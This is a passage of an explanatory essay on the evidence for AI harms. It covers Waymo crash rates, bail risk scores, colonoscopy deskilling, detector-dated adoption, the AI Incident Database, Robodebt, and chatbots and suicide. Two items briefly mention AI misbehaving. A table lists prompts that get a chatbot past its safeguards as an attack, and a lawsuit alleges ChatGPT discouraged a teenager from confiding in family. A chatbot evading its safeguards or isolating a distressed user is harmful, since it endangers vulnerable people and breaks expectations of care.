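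The language model classified crash types with 74% accuracy overall, but it did much worse when the driverless car had struck the other vehicle. The recorded points of contact showed this in 26 crashes, and the model reached the same conclusion from the written description in only 7. Companies write the descriptions, and Jang thinks the model picked up their framing, so Jang used the recorded points of contact for the rear-end ratio. The IIHS researchers relied on the written descriptions to identify the striking vehicle, so their finding that Waymo's cars hit others from behind 91% less often than human drivers deserves more caution than their overall rate.

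### Compliance records as evidence

The federal crash reports exist mainly to help NHTSA find defects and order recalls. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that the accuracy of such records does not make them valid comparisons of safety. A company's crash count depends on how much it drives, where it drives and what it has to report, as well as how safely its cars behave. Of the 736 crashes that IIHS examined, 488 involved Waymo and 53 involved Zoox, another robotaxi company. Without mileage, these counts do not show which company's cars are safer.

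Lin and colleagues make the same objection to California's disengagement reports, in which companies listed each time automation was switched off during a test. Companies chose their own routes and testing strategies, so a cautious company on difficult streets could report more disengagements than a careless one on easy streets. Lin and colleagues recommend starting with the claim someone wants to make, then checking that the outcome, exposure, operating conditions and comparison group all fit it.

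They regard studies that adjust for exposure as stronger evidence, and the IIHS study answers much of their objection. It compares crashes per mile, applies a similar reporting standard to driverless cars and human drivers, and compares driving in roughly the same places on the same kinds of road. Its conclusion is also limited to Waymo's driverless cars in the places studied, so it does not support a claim about Waymo in a snowy city or about automated driving in general.

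A harder problem is that the company with the best data also has an interest in the result. Waymo supplies the mileage, writes the crash descriptions and decides which comparisons to feature on its website. According to its release notes (Waymo, 2025), the site began in June 2025 to focus on serious injuries, airbag deployments and injuries of any kind, because Waymo considers these direct measures of safety. The choice is reasonable, since minor crashes are hard to compare, but it also moved the least favourable comparisons off the main page, though they remain in the site's downloads. Benchmarks also change between editions. Waymo's serious-injury benchmark for San Francisco was 0.43 per million miles in its figures through December 2025, and 0.39 six months later.

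Waymo's crash reports are public, and the company publishes its mileage and benchmark data, so other researchers can repeat the calculations with different choices. They still have to trust the mileage. Correcting an overstatement would shrink the difference that IIHS found, but would erase it only if Waymo had reported more than three times its actual miles, because 64 crashes match the human rate only over about 16 million miles.

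Teoh and colleagues doubt that researchers can keep reading every crash description as fleets grow. The federal order's higher damage threshold, in force since June 2025, should reduce the number of reports of trivial crashes, but it makes counts from before and after the change hard to compare. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require every company to report mileage by month and location, with separate totals for driverless and supervised driving. Until then, nobody outside Zoox can tell whether the 10 Zoox crashes that IIHS judged reportable or possibly reportable amount to a high or low crash rate.

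## Before-and-after studies of AI adoption

Courts and hospitals usually adopt AI without running a trial, and they rarely have an outside error rate for comparison, such as the one Waymo has from police crash records. They have their own records from before and after the change, but simply comparing the two periods mixes the AI's effect with the effects of everything else that changed in the meantime. Researchers therefore often use *difference-in-differences*, which takes the change at places that adopted the AI and subtracts the change over the same period at places that did not.

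In an invented example, some hospitals adopt an AI system that checks prescriptions. The table gives medication harms per 1,000 patients.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals that adopt AI | 30 | 24 | −6 |
| Hospitals that do not | 28 | 25 | −3 |

Harm fell by 3 even where there was no AI, perhaps because of better training or healthier patients. If the adopting hospitals would have improved by the same amount without the AI, they would have reached 27. They reached 24, so the estimated effect of the AI is a further fall of 3.

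The two groups can start at different levels, but the comparison assumes that harm would have changed equally in both without the AI. Statisticians call this assumption *parallel trends*. Nobody can check it directly, because nobody can observe what would have happened at the adopting hospitals without the AI. It also depends on whether the change is measured as a number or a proportion. If the general trend cuts harm by the same proportion everywhere, the adopting hospitals would have reached 30 × 25/28, or 26.8, without the AI, and the AI's effect would be 2.8. The choice of scale matters more when the groups start further apart.

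Suppose that in the month they adopted the AI, the hospitals also began requiring a second nurse to check every dose. The figures and the estimate stay the same, but the 3 now measures the combined effect of the AI and the rule, and the rule may account for all of it. Difference-in-differences removes a trend that both groups share, but it cannot separate these two effects because the other hospitals had neither the AI nor the rule. Separating them would require data from hospitals that introduced the rule without the AI.

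Hospitals also choose when to adopt the software, and managers may buy it because they have just had an unusually bad year. Such years tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. In that case, some of the fall from 30 to 24 would have happened without the software.

### Kentucky's bail reform

A law that Kentucky introduced in June 2011 created a situation similar to that of the hospitals with the new rule. The law, House Bill 463, changed several parts of criminal justice at once. One part concerned a risk score that the state's pretrial officers already calculated for people under arrest. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used the law to separate the effect of a score from the effect of a recommendation based on it.

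The score came from a checklist rather than a learning system. It gave each defendant 0 to 24 points, mostly for criminal history, to predict whether the person would miss court or be arrested again. An officer telephoned a judge within 24 hours of the booking to describe the case, and the judge decided on bail in a few minutes. The officer could mention whether the defendant was low risk (0 to 5 points), moderate risk (6 to 13) or high risk (14 or more), but did not give the points.

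The law made it compulsory for judges to consider the risk level but did not change how that level was calculated. It recommended release without a money payment for everyone at low or moderate risk and made no recommendation for people at high risk. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason, even one as short as "flight risk".

About 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges had been releasing only 32% of defendants without demanding money, so the law required a very large change. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) calculated that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had followed the recommendations, but it rose by only 4.

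Albright measured a different outcome, the decision not to demand money, and found a larger change. She used about 131,000 cases to compare low- and moderate-risk defendants with high-risk ones before and after the law. The share released without a money payment rose by 15 percentage points more in the low- and moderate-risk group, which had the recommendation, from a starting level of 31%. This can fit with a rise of only 4 points in all releases, with or without payment, because some defendants who didn't have to pay would otherwise have paid and gone home. The two studies also use different samples.

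The 15 points are still the effect of a bundle. Albright dealt with two other parts of it:

- The law told police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences, which changed the mix of people reaching a judge. Albright left out the offences affected.
- Some judges may have ignored the risk level until the law made them consider it. Part of the 15 points could then come from newly using the prediction, not from the recommendation.

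To deal with the second problem, Albright compared defendants just below and just above the cut-off between moderate and high risk. A person with 13 points and a person with 14 are almost equally risky, but after the law only the first had a recommendation for release. The two also had different labels, and defendants just above the cut-off were more likely to have a prior felony conviction. Both differences also existed before the law, so she measured the gap in the share released without a money payment and subtracted the gap before the law from the gap after it. The table shows the gap in percentage points.

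| Cut-off | Gap before the law | Gap after the law | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate or high risk (recommendation changes) | 6.5 | 12.7 | 6.2 |
| Low or moderate risk (only the label changes) | 7.9 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

The second row shows how often judges already used the labels before the law. People on both sides of that cut-off received the same recommendation after the law, and neither side received one before, so any gap comes from the label. If every judge used the labels after the law, the gaps of 7.9 before it and 9.9 after it imply that judges already used them in about 80% of cases (7.9 / 9.9 = 0.80). Increased use of the labels in the remaining 20% could explain a small part of the 6.2 points in the first row. Albright calculates that the recommendation itself accounts for between 4.6 and 6.2 points, a 30% to 40% rise in lenient decisions for people near the cut-off.

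That range is less certain than it looks, because it was calculated as if the gaps in the table were exact. The score's formula changed in March 2011, so Albright had less than three months of comparable cases from before the law, and the difference of 2.0 was not statistically significant. The short period also makes it hard to tell whether the two groups were already diverging before the law, although her monthly figures show no sign of this. Judges treated high-risk defendants almost the same before and after the law, which is some evidence that they did not offset their new leniency by being harsher to others.

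Albright also looked separately at people arrested for minor offences who had no risk points, and the results support the main finding. Judges could already see that these people were low risk, so the label added no information, but releases without a money payment still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%. She suggests that judges are more willing to release a defendant when a recommendation shifts some of the blame for any later crime to the legislature. The results fit that explanation, but they also fit simpler ones. Judges may have felt they should respect the legislature's wishes, or may have preferred not to have to state a reason.

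None of the rise can come from better predictions, because the formula was the same before and after. Near the cut-off, wider use of the existing predictions accounts for at most 1.6 of the 6.2 points. The rest comes from where the legislature set the cut-off. To match the judges' existing habits, it would have had to recommend release only below 4 points instead of below 14. With a cut-off of 2 points, the same software's recommendations would have been stricter than those habits. The randomised trial in Dane County showed judges a score and a recommendation together, so researchers could not separate the effects of the two in this way.

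The judges account for the gap between the 37-point change that the recommendations implied and the 4-point change that followed. In slides on the same research, Albright reports that judges departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk. An audit of the score alone would miss that disparity, since the recommendation was identical for both. Neither study establishes whether the reform reduced harm overall, which also depends on how many of the additional people released went on to commit crimes and how many had been jailed needlessly.

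### Doctors who have grown used to AI

In Kentucky, the rules around the software changed while the software stayed the same. AI can also change the people who work with it, which shifts the baseline of unaided human performance. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked for such a change at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. It compared how well the same doctors performed without the AI, rather than with it, before and after it became part of their routine.

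The usual measure of colonoscopy quality is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of procedures in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. A higher rate means fewer later cancers and deaths. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, the study covered 19 experienced doctors and 1,443 colonoscopies performed without AI. The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months after.

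The fall of 6.0 percentage points has a 95% interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so chance is unlikely to explain it. If the earlier rate had continued, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the 648 patients. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for other recorded differences.

However, the study has no equivalent of the second row of the opening table, the hospitals that did not adopt AI. If rates had also fallen by 3 points at clinics without AI that winter or spring, only half of the decline could be due to AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* lists general trends, seasonal variation and a changed mix of patients as possible causes, and notes that the review's search found direct evidence of lost skill only in this study. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, similarly warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against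 concluding that AI alone had caused the decline.

By contrast, the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes a study by Okumura and colleagues as reassuring on this question. Doctors could plausibly learn from software that keeps pointing out growths they have missed, or they could come to rely on it and search less carefully. Which effect is stronger may differ between clinics. I think the Polish result is a good reason to measure doctors' unaided performance elsewhere, but it doesn't establish that using AI makes them less skilled.

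If the effect is real, it complicates every comparison between people with AI and people without it. Suppose doctors detect adenomas in 28% of patients before they start using AI, and afterwards in 30% when the AI is on and 22% when it is off.

| Comparison | Apparent effect of AI |
|---|---|
| AI on and AI off, both after adoption | 8 points better |
| AI on after adoption and no AI before it | 2 points better |
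| AI off after adoption and no AI before it | 6 points worse |

A trial in which these doctors alternate between using and not using the software would measure the 8-point difference. A clinic deciding whether to adopt it should expect a difference of only 2 points, because its doctors have not yet lost any skill. The third row matters to patients seen on a day when the system is down.

Whether adoption helps patients overall then depends on how often colonoscopies are done without AI. If a quarter are still done without it, the clinic gains 2 points in three quarters of cases and loses 6 in the rest, for a net change of zero (0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 6 = 0). The clinic gains overall only if the unaided share is below a quarter. Detection may also vary with the setting for reasons unrelated to skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* observes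 that randomised trials led people to expect higher detection rates from AI, but more recent studies of ordinary practice have cast doubt on the gain.

The decline would also lower any safety standard based on current human performance, so worse software would pass. A clinic can prevent this by basing the standard on performance from before adoption, if it kept a record.

### When the first detection sets the date

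The Polish clinics knew when they had introduced AI, but many other uses have no recorded start date because people simply start using a chatbot. Researchers may then date adoption from the first trace of AI in what people produce. *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet, 2026) shows that dating adoption this way can create an apparent effect even if AI has none.

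They were responding to a 2025 study in *Science* in which Kusumegi and colleagues examined whether scientists post more papers once they begin using language models. Kusumegi's team ran a text detector on the abstracts of papers posted after ChatGPT's release and dated each scientist's adoption to the first month with a flagged abstract. The team then compared adopters' output before and after that month with the output of scientists the detector never flagged. Output seemed to rise after adoption and stay higher.

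A scientist who posts more papers in a month is more likely to have at least one flagged. If the detector flags each paper independently with probability *p*, the probability of at least one flag among *n* papers is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 0.3, that is 30% for one paper and 76% for four. The supposed month of adoption therefore tends to be one in which the scientist posted more papers than usual.

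The month just before the first flagged paper tends to have few papers. By definition it contains no flagged paper, and months with few papers are the most likely to contain none. Later months aren't selected this way, so their ordinary output looks like an improvement.

Renault and colleagues derive the size of the error for a simple case, in which output varies at random around a constant average (a Poisson distribution). If a scientist averages one paper a month and *p* is 0.3, expected output is 0.7 papers in the month before the first flag, about 1.86 in the month of the flag and 1.0 in every month after it. A researcher who used the month before the flag as the baseline would report a lasting increase of 43% (1.0 / 0.7), although the scientist's habits never changed. The ratio of later output to this baseline is 1 / (1 − *p*), however productive the scientist is.

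They confirmed this with 1,000 simulations of 100,000 scientists over 30 months, in which AI had no effect on output. When they dated adoption by the first flag, the standard statistical test wrongly found an increase in 99.8% of the simulations. When they assigned the dates at random, it did so in 4.9%, about what a test at the 5% level should produce. More modern versions of difference-in-differences gave similar results, because the error comes from the dates, not the estimation method.

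A simulation can show that an error is possible, but not that it affected real data. Renault and colleagues therefore rebuilt the study from public records of scientific preprints and found a similar rise. They then ran three *placebo tests*, which kept the dating rule but removed any information about the use of AI. The table gives their average coefficients as approximate percentages.

| What triggers the "adoption" date | Average coefficient | Apparent rise in output |
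|---|---|---|
| AI-text detector, after ChatGPT's release | 0.36 | 43% |
| Flags assigned to papers at random | 0.30 | 35% |
| The word "data", "paper" or "find" in the abstract | 0.37 | 45% |
| AI-text detector, before ChatGPT existed | 0.11 | 12% |

Random flags still produced a rise in real publication records, so the dating rule alone is enough to create one. The rise grew with the share of papers flagged, from a coefficient of 0.16 at 10% to 0.44 at 30%. The test with ordinary words such as "data" gave a rise as large as the original, though starting to use such words would not plausibly make a scientist more productive. The last test applied the real detector to papers from January 2020 to June 2022, before ChatGPT was released, using a false release date in December 2020.

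The difference between the 0.36 and the 0.11 cannot be credited to AI, because the detector flagged fewer papers in the earlier period, and fewer flags produce a smaller error. Renault and colleagues conclude that a rise of this shape is not evidence for or against an effect of AI on scientists' output. They do not estimate how much of the original result is real.

The published graph also left out the month of adoption. When Renault and colleagues restored it using the original study's code, the graph showed a sharp jump in output that month. Readers who had seen the jump might have questioned the dating rule.

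Studies of harm can go wrong in the same way. Researchers might date a hospital ward's adoption of AI by the first AI-written note in its files, then compare the number of errors before and after that date. The first such note is more likely to appear when the ward is busy, because staff write more notes then. They also have more opportunities for error, so errors would seem to rise after adoption. Counting errors per patient would remove much of the problem, though not all of it if hurried staff also make more errors per patient. Dating adoption by the first reported AI error would be worse, because every earlier month would have no reported AI errors by definition.

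### Young workers in exposed jobs

To avoid relying on individual adoption dates, labour-market researchers have compared whole occupations. They rate jobs by how much of the work AI could do, then check whether employment has fallen in the highly rated jobs since capable chatbots appeared. They call these jobs "exposed" to AI, in a different sense from exposure in a crash rate, because an exposed worker's employer may not use AI at all.

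*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) finds that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI is 19% below that of their peers. If AI caused the whole gap, it would be one of the clearest measured harms to a particular group.

Lambert and Schindler offer remote work as a competing explanation. It is hard to rule out because most work that AI can do takes place on a screen, and so can be done from home. Employers might hire fewer beginners for such jobs if beginners are harder to train remotely. In a hypothetical case, remote work cuts youth employment by 20% in every job that can be done from home, and AI has no effect. If 90% of jobs exposed to AI and 20% of other jobs can be done from home, youth employment falls by 18% in exposed jobs and by 4% elsewhere. A study that ignored remote work would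 attribute the 14-point difference to AI.

Researchers can directly address the overlap between AI exposure and remote work by comparing exposed and unexposed jobs that are equally suitable for remote work. In the 2025 first version of their study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported that the decline remained when they left out occupations suited to remote work. This is evidence that remote work is not the whole explanation, but most highly exposed jobs can be done from home, and the few that cannot may be unusual. Remote work spread in 2020 and ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, but this gap is of limited help in separating their effects because a company may take years to rethink how many beginners it hires.

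A gap between two groups also does not measure how many jobs were lost. If 100 young people work in exposed jobs and 100 in other jobs, and ten move from the first group to the second, the groups become 90 and 110, and employment in exposed jobs is 18% lower than in the others. Nobody has lost work, although the ten may have settled for lower pay or a career they did not want. Difference-in-differences assumes that the change does not affect the comparison group, but in a labour market people displaced from one group often end up in the other.

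### Checks that make a study more credible

Researchers can rule out specific ways the parallel trends assumption could fail, but no single test can prove that it holds. The table lists the most useful checks for a study of AI and harm.

| Check | What it rules out | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the groups' trends over a long period before adoption | A difference that began before the AI | Another change in the same month |
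| Take the adoption date from a contract or software log | A date that depends on the outcome, as with the first detected text | Adoption in response to a bad year |
| Repeat the analysis with false dates or meaningless flags | A design that finds effects where there are none | A real effect with a cause other than AI |
| Include places that made the other changes without the AI | Credit or blame that belongs to a new rule or fewer staff | Differences in how each place carried out the changes |
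| Leave out cases that another reform affected | A change in the mix of cases | Results that apply only to the cases left in |
| Test an outcome that the AI could not influence | A general improvement or decline at the adopting sites | A second change aimed at the same outcome |
| Record unaided performance before adoption and repeat the test later | A benefit that comes only from weaker human performance | Loss of skill from some other cause |

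The first check may find no problem only because the data are too poor to show one. With three months of noisy records, for example, two groups could be moving apart quite fast without the researchers noticing. They should therefore state the smallest earlier difference they could have detected and whether a difference of that size could explain their result.

Researchers can also learn from the removal of AI. If harm falls when a hospital installs a system and rises again when it switches the system off, a steady trend or a permanent new rule is unlikely to have caused both changes. But other changes can coincide with a withdrawal too. Albright describes Hausman's study of US immigration detention, where release rates fell by half after the agency removed release recommendations from its software. The agency had changed the software's risk predictions at the same time, so the fall cannot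 be attributed to either change alone.

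## Incident reports and official inquiries

Incident reports start with a harm and trace its causes, whereas trials and before-and-after studies start with a set of cases and count the harms among them. Incident reports can describe closely how an AI system was involved, but their writers rarely know how many similar cases ended well, or how many would have ended badly without the AI.

The most comprehensive collection is the AI Incident Database, a non-profit project that started in November 2020. It contains more than 1,200 incidents, including near misses, according to Hoffmann (2025), *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). An entry may cover a single event or many events that a journalist combined into one story.

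The database depends on press coverage. Before a harm gets into it, someone has to notice the harm, connect it with an AI system and interest a reporter. A patient whose insurer refuses a claim may never learn that software was involved, and a refusal for one person is seldom news. The number of recorded incidents is therefore a product of three quantities:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harms per use × share of harms that reach the database

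Hoffmann counts 279 new incidents in the first part of 2025 and takes the recent surge as a sign that prevention efforts may be falling short. Total harm may well be growing, but the count cannot show whether each use of AI is becoming more dangerous. If use tripled, harms per use halved, and the press reported twice as large a share of those harms, recorded incidents would triple (3 × 0.5 × 2), while total harm would rise by only half.

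The database also has no baseline. For example, it contains at least eleven wrongful arrests that followed mistakes by facial recognition software. To find out whether the software makes wrongful arrests more common, a researcher would also need to know how many searches the police ran and how often they arrest the wrong person when they rely on witnesses alone.

### Six mechanisms of harm

Incident reports help show where in a procedure things went wrong. Hoffmann used more than 200 of them to identify six mechanisms by which AI becomes involved in harm.

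| Mechanism | How the harm comes about | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | Developers build the system to do harm | Apps that make sexual images of people without their consent |
| Misuse | Users turn a system to a harmful purpose its developers did not intend | Hateful recordings in the cloned voices of celebrities |
| Attack | An attacker interferes with the system's behaviour | Prompts that get a chatbot past its safeguards |
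| AI failure | The system makes an error, breaks down or gives biased results | Wrongful arrests after a false facial match |
| Failure of human oversight | People who should catch the system's mistakes miss them | Drivers who stop watching the road when driver assistance is on |
| Integration harm | The system works as intended but does damage in its setting | Starbucks scheduling software that gave staff unpredictable hours |

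Hoffmann checked the categories by applying them to a random sample of 200 incidents. She linked 89 to AI failure, more than to any other mechanism. Some incidents involved several mechanisms. In 48, she could not distinguish harm by design from misuse, because outsiders rarely know which model a wrongdoer used.

The database depends on what the press reports, so it doesn't establish that failures cause about 45% of the harm from AI. Suppose there are 1,000 AI failures and 1,000 cases of integration harm, and the press reports one in ten of the failures and one in a hundred of the integration cases. The database would then hold 100 failures and 10 integration harms. Hoffmann herself suspects that it under-represents integration harm because such cases are less spectacular.

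One of her examples of failed oversight comes from Britain, where immigrants had to pass an English test. The testing company, ETS, used voice recognition software to find candidates who had sent someone else to sit the test, and two employees had to agree before ETS declared a result invalid. Over three years, the software flagged 97% of the recordings. The reviewers still declared more than half of the flagged tests invalid, and the government cancelled visas and began deportations based on their list.

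The software flagged 97% of candidates, so a flag was almost no evidence of cheating. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a flagged candidate cheated is at most the overall share of cheats divided by 0.97. If 20% of all candidates had cheated, at most 20.6% of flagged candidates could have. Anyone who looked at the totals could have seen this without knowing how the software worked. Hoffmann thinks the reviewers probably trusted the software too much, though it is unclear whether they had any training in comparing voices. Better software or a reviewer who noticed the 97% could have prevented much of the harm, so the case belongs under both AI failure and failed oversight.

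Chicago police caused harm with ShotSpotter, a system that uses microphones to detect gunfire, and the harm did not depend on the system making mistakes. After the police adopted it, it led to about 70 dispatches a day, twice the earlier number. A 2024 evaluation found that officers took longer than before to reach 911 callers and were less likely to arrest the perpetrator. This is an interaction in the sense of the two-by-two table, because the same microphones might delay nobody in a city with idle patrols. Victims could hardly report the harm, since a caller doesn't know that the nearest car has gone to investigate a noise elsewhere.

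Hoffmann's method counts an event as AI harm only if the system's behaviour is directly linked to the harm. Such a link shows that the AI was involved, but not that the harm would have been prevented without it.

### Robodebt: the same sum with and without a computer

An official inquiry can go much further than a press report because it can obtain internal documents and question the people who made the decisions. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) did this for an Australian programme that demanded money from people who had supposedly been overpaid welfare. The programme's software did not use machine learning. *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (Murray, Cheong and Paterson, 2023) describes it as a comparatively simple algorithm, and the Commission found its rules "extremely rigid", according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review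 body*. The simplicity of the calculation makes it easier than in most AI cases to separate the software's part in the harm from that of the procedure around it.

Welfare entitlements depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office had only the total that an employer reported for a longer period, often a full year. The scheme divided this total evenly across the fortnights. In an invented example with simplified rules, a woman earns $1,000 a fortnight for half a year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, when she earns nothing. Her employer reports $13,000, which is $500 for each of the year's 26 fortnights. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $100, she appears to have received (500 − 100) × 0.5 = $200 too much in each of her 13 fortnights on benefits. This calculation gives a debt of $2,600 although she owes nothing, and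 a clerk doing it by hand would get the same result.

Some parts of Robodebt were old. The Department of Human Services had been comparing tax and welfare records for years. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (April 2017) says that the comparisons found roughly 300,000 discrepancies a year, of which officers investigated the 20,000 that seemed most suspicious. Officers asked recipients for payslips and, if necessary, required employers to supply payroll records. They sometimes averaged income too. *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration* (July 2017), a paper by four members of the Ombudsman's staff (Meers, Durvasula and colleagues), explains that departmental guidelines allowed this only after officers had tried every possible way to get the real figures.

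The department changed this procedure before automating it. From July 2015, in what it called an interim process, staff applied by hand the approach that the online system would later use.

| | Manual process before July 2015 | Interim manual process | Online system, from 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of averaged income | Last resort | Whenever the recipient did not supply other figures | Same as interim |
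| Who had to find old pay records | Recipient, then officer | Recipient | Recipient |
| Staff involvement | Throughout | Throughout | As little as possible |
| Cases | About 20,000 a year | 100,000 in all | 783,000 planned for 2016–17 |

In the interim process, staff followed the changed procedure by hand, without the automation. Institutions seldom have such a comparison, and it gives a rough idea of what the computer added. Staff also ran the 2015 pilot by hand. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* includes the Commission's conclusion from that pilot that, at full scale, about 60% of cases could be expected to end in a debt based on averaging, and therefore probably in a wrong one. Only about 40% of the people in the pilots had contacted the department. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), which quotes the Commission's overview at length, reports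 that after the online system started, the share with averaged debts reached 76%, or 99,404 people, by late January 2017.

On these figures, most of the averaging came from the new rule about evidence, and moving online added perhaps 16 percentage points. That difference is approximate because the people in the pilot may not have been typical, and some who did make contact may also have had their income averaged, which would make the true difference smaller.

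Part of the difference may also come from how the department designed its letters and screens, rather than from automation itself. The department deliberately left its compliance division's phone number off the letters to push people online. Some recipients then confirmed the annual figure, which was correct, without any warning that the department would spread it over the whole year and bill them for a debt.

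Automation had more effect on the number of cases. The interim process handled five times the old annual number in roughly a year, and the online system was planned to handle almost eight times as many as the interim process. The Ombudsman reported that about 20% of the people who received a letter were found to have no debt after they explained their circumstances, much the same share as under the old manual process. At that rate, increasing the number of cases from 20,000 to 783,000 a year would increase the number of people needlessly troubled from 4,000 to 156,600.

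The similar 20% figures are weak evidence that the new process was as accurate as the old one, although the Ombudsman found them reassuring. Only people who answered could show that they owed nothing. If someone had moved house and never saw the letter, the department charged the debt and did not learn the person's real income. This is the same selective-labels problem as in the Wisconsin bail trial. The old process had also concentrated on the most suspicious files, so extending it to hundreds of thousands of less suspicious ones should have raised the share of people with no debt. Because the share stayed the same, many people who owed nothing may have failed to clear themselves.

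The department later redesigned the online system. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's follow-up report, *Centrelink's Automated Debt Raising*, states that the share of debts reduced or cancelled after a person made contact fell from about 16% to about 8%. The scheme had improved greatly by this measure, but it was still charging people based on averaged income without legal authority.

### Faults in law, in staffing and in software

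The department responsible for welfare policy knew about the legal problem from the start. Its own lawyers advised in late 2014 that averaging income might not be consistent with the law, and a briefing to ministers in February 2015 mentioned that the law would have to change. The proposal that went to Cabinet left out averaging and claimed that the method of calculating payments would stay the same. In November 2019, the Federal Court declared that averaged tax data could not establish a debt. The government eventually repaid $746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled a further $1.751 billion in debts. Better software would not have fixed the problem, because averaged income could not prove a debt whether a person or a computer did the averaging.

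Other faults were in the software. It sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, and when it failed to match two versions of an employer's name, it could count the same earnings twice. A long-serving employee complained that staff were not allowed to check the system's results against evidence that recipients or employers had already supplied. The department publicly dismissed the complaints but introduced a manual check. Here the automation and the loss of checking made each other worse, since an officer reading the file would have caught many of the double entries.

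Robodebt's interim process had a human in every case, but the humans followed a rule that produced false debts. This is evidence against a simple reading of how a lawyer, Raymond Sun, summed up the Commission's message in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*: "There should have been a human in the loop". The Commission's own wording, which Murray and colleagues quote, is more careful. It says there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating and notifying debts under the online system. For human involvement to make a difference, an officer needed the authority to reject an averaged figure and the time to obtain a real one.

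The inquiry could sort the faults by kind but could not determine how many false debts each had caused. The department told the Ombudsman that it had never modelled how many debts were likely to be too high or too low. The Ombudsman's report describes five people whose combined debts fell from $16,211 to $1,210 when better information became available. These cases show that large errors happened, but not how often, because the Ombudsman chose them as illustrations.

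Inquiries also depend on the honesty of the people they question. The Royal Commission later found that officials had concealed critical information from the Ombudsman in 2017, including at first the 2014 legal advice. Ministers then cited the Ombudsman's report as proof that the scheme was lawful. An inquiry's findings also depend on its scope, since an investigation into individuals will attribute causes to individuals. The National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) heard from more than 40 witnesses about the conduct of six people referred to it by the Royal Commission, but its task explicitly excluded re-examining the scheme as a whole.

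Hoffmann describes a court case in Arkansas that uncovered errors in an algorithm. The state had begun using it to decide how many hours of home care disabled people should receive under Medicaid, the public health insurance scheme for people on low incomes. Many lost a large part of their care although their health had not changed since the previous year. The lawsuit forced an inspection of the software, which showed that it mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy and had miscalculated the hours of more than 19% of the people in the programme. Those errors can be attributed to the software because the state's own rules provide a correct answer to compare them with. The other cuts may have followed from the rules themselves. Robodebt was almost the reverse case, since the averaging worked as designed and the problem lay in what its designers intended it to do.

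### Chatbots and suicide

Court cases and news reports have also linked chatbots to suicides. These reports deserve serious attention, but suicide is common enough worldwide that many people who die by it will have used a chatbot shortly beforehand, even if chatbots have no effect on the risk.

OpenAI (2025), in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or about 1.2 million of roughly 800 million people at the time, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The figure measures how often people in distress talk to ChatGPT. It does not show how many of them later harmed themselves, how many would have been equally distressed without it, or whether the conversations helped or harmed them. A researcher would need to compare what happened to these users with what happened to similar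 people who had no chatbot to talk to.

The World Health Organization (2025), in *Suicide worldwide in 2021*, puts the number of suicides that year at 727,000, or roughly 9 per 100,000 people. If 1.2 billion people use chatbots every week and die by suicide at the same rate as everyone else, the expected number of deaths among them is:

1,200,000,000 × 9 / 100,000 = 108,000 a year

Even if chatbots had no effect, there would be about 2,080 deaths a week among people who had recently used one. A 1% rise in the rate would add 1,080 deaths a year, which would be a very serious harm, and a 1% fall would prevent as many.

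Neither change would be visible in the total. Chatbot users differ from the world population in age, income and country, and nobody knows their suicide rate exactly. If the true rate without chatbots were 8 or 10 per 100,000 instead of 9, the expected number of deaths would be 96,000 or 120,000, a difference more than twenty times the size of the effect. Random assignment would remove that problem, but a trial would need about 1.7 billion people in each group, followed for a year, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1% change. Researchers could more realistically look for larger effects in groups at high risk, or test whether a change to a chatbot's responses leads more people to contact a crisis service.

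Comparing users with non-users would not settle the matter either. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) point out in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* that if someone becomes more isolated while using an assistant, the assistant may be contributing to the isolation, the person may have turned to it because they were isolated, or both.

A court hearing an individual case can obtain the full conversations, find out whether the safeguards worked and learn what the company knew about their weaknesses. It can then decide whether the company was careless and whether, on the balance of the evidence, its product contributed to a particular death. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in California in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old boy allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI answered that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.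 Both accounts may be accurate, and the court can check each against the records.

A court could rightly find for the parents even if chatbots do not raise the suicide rate. If chatbots contributed to 3,000 deaths a year and prevented 3,000 others, the rate would stay the same, but the family of each person who died could have a valid claim. A defect that a court uncovers in one case can also be worth fixing for all users, even if no one has measured its overall effect.

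### Direct and indirect causes in European law

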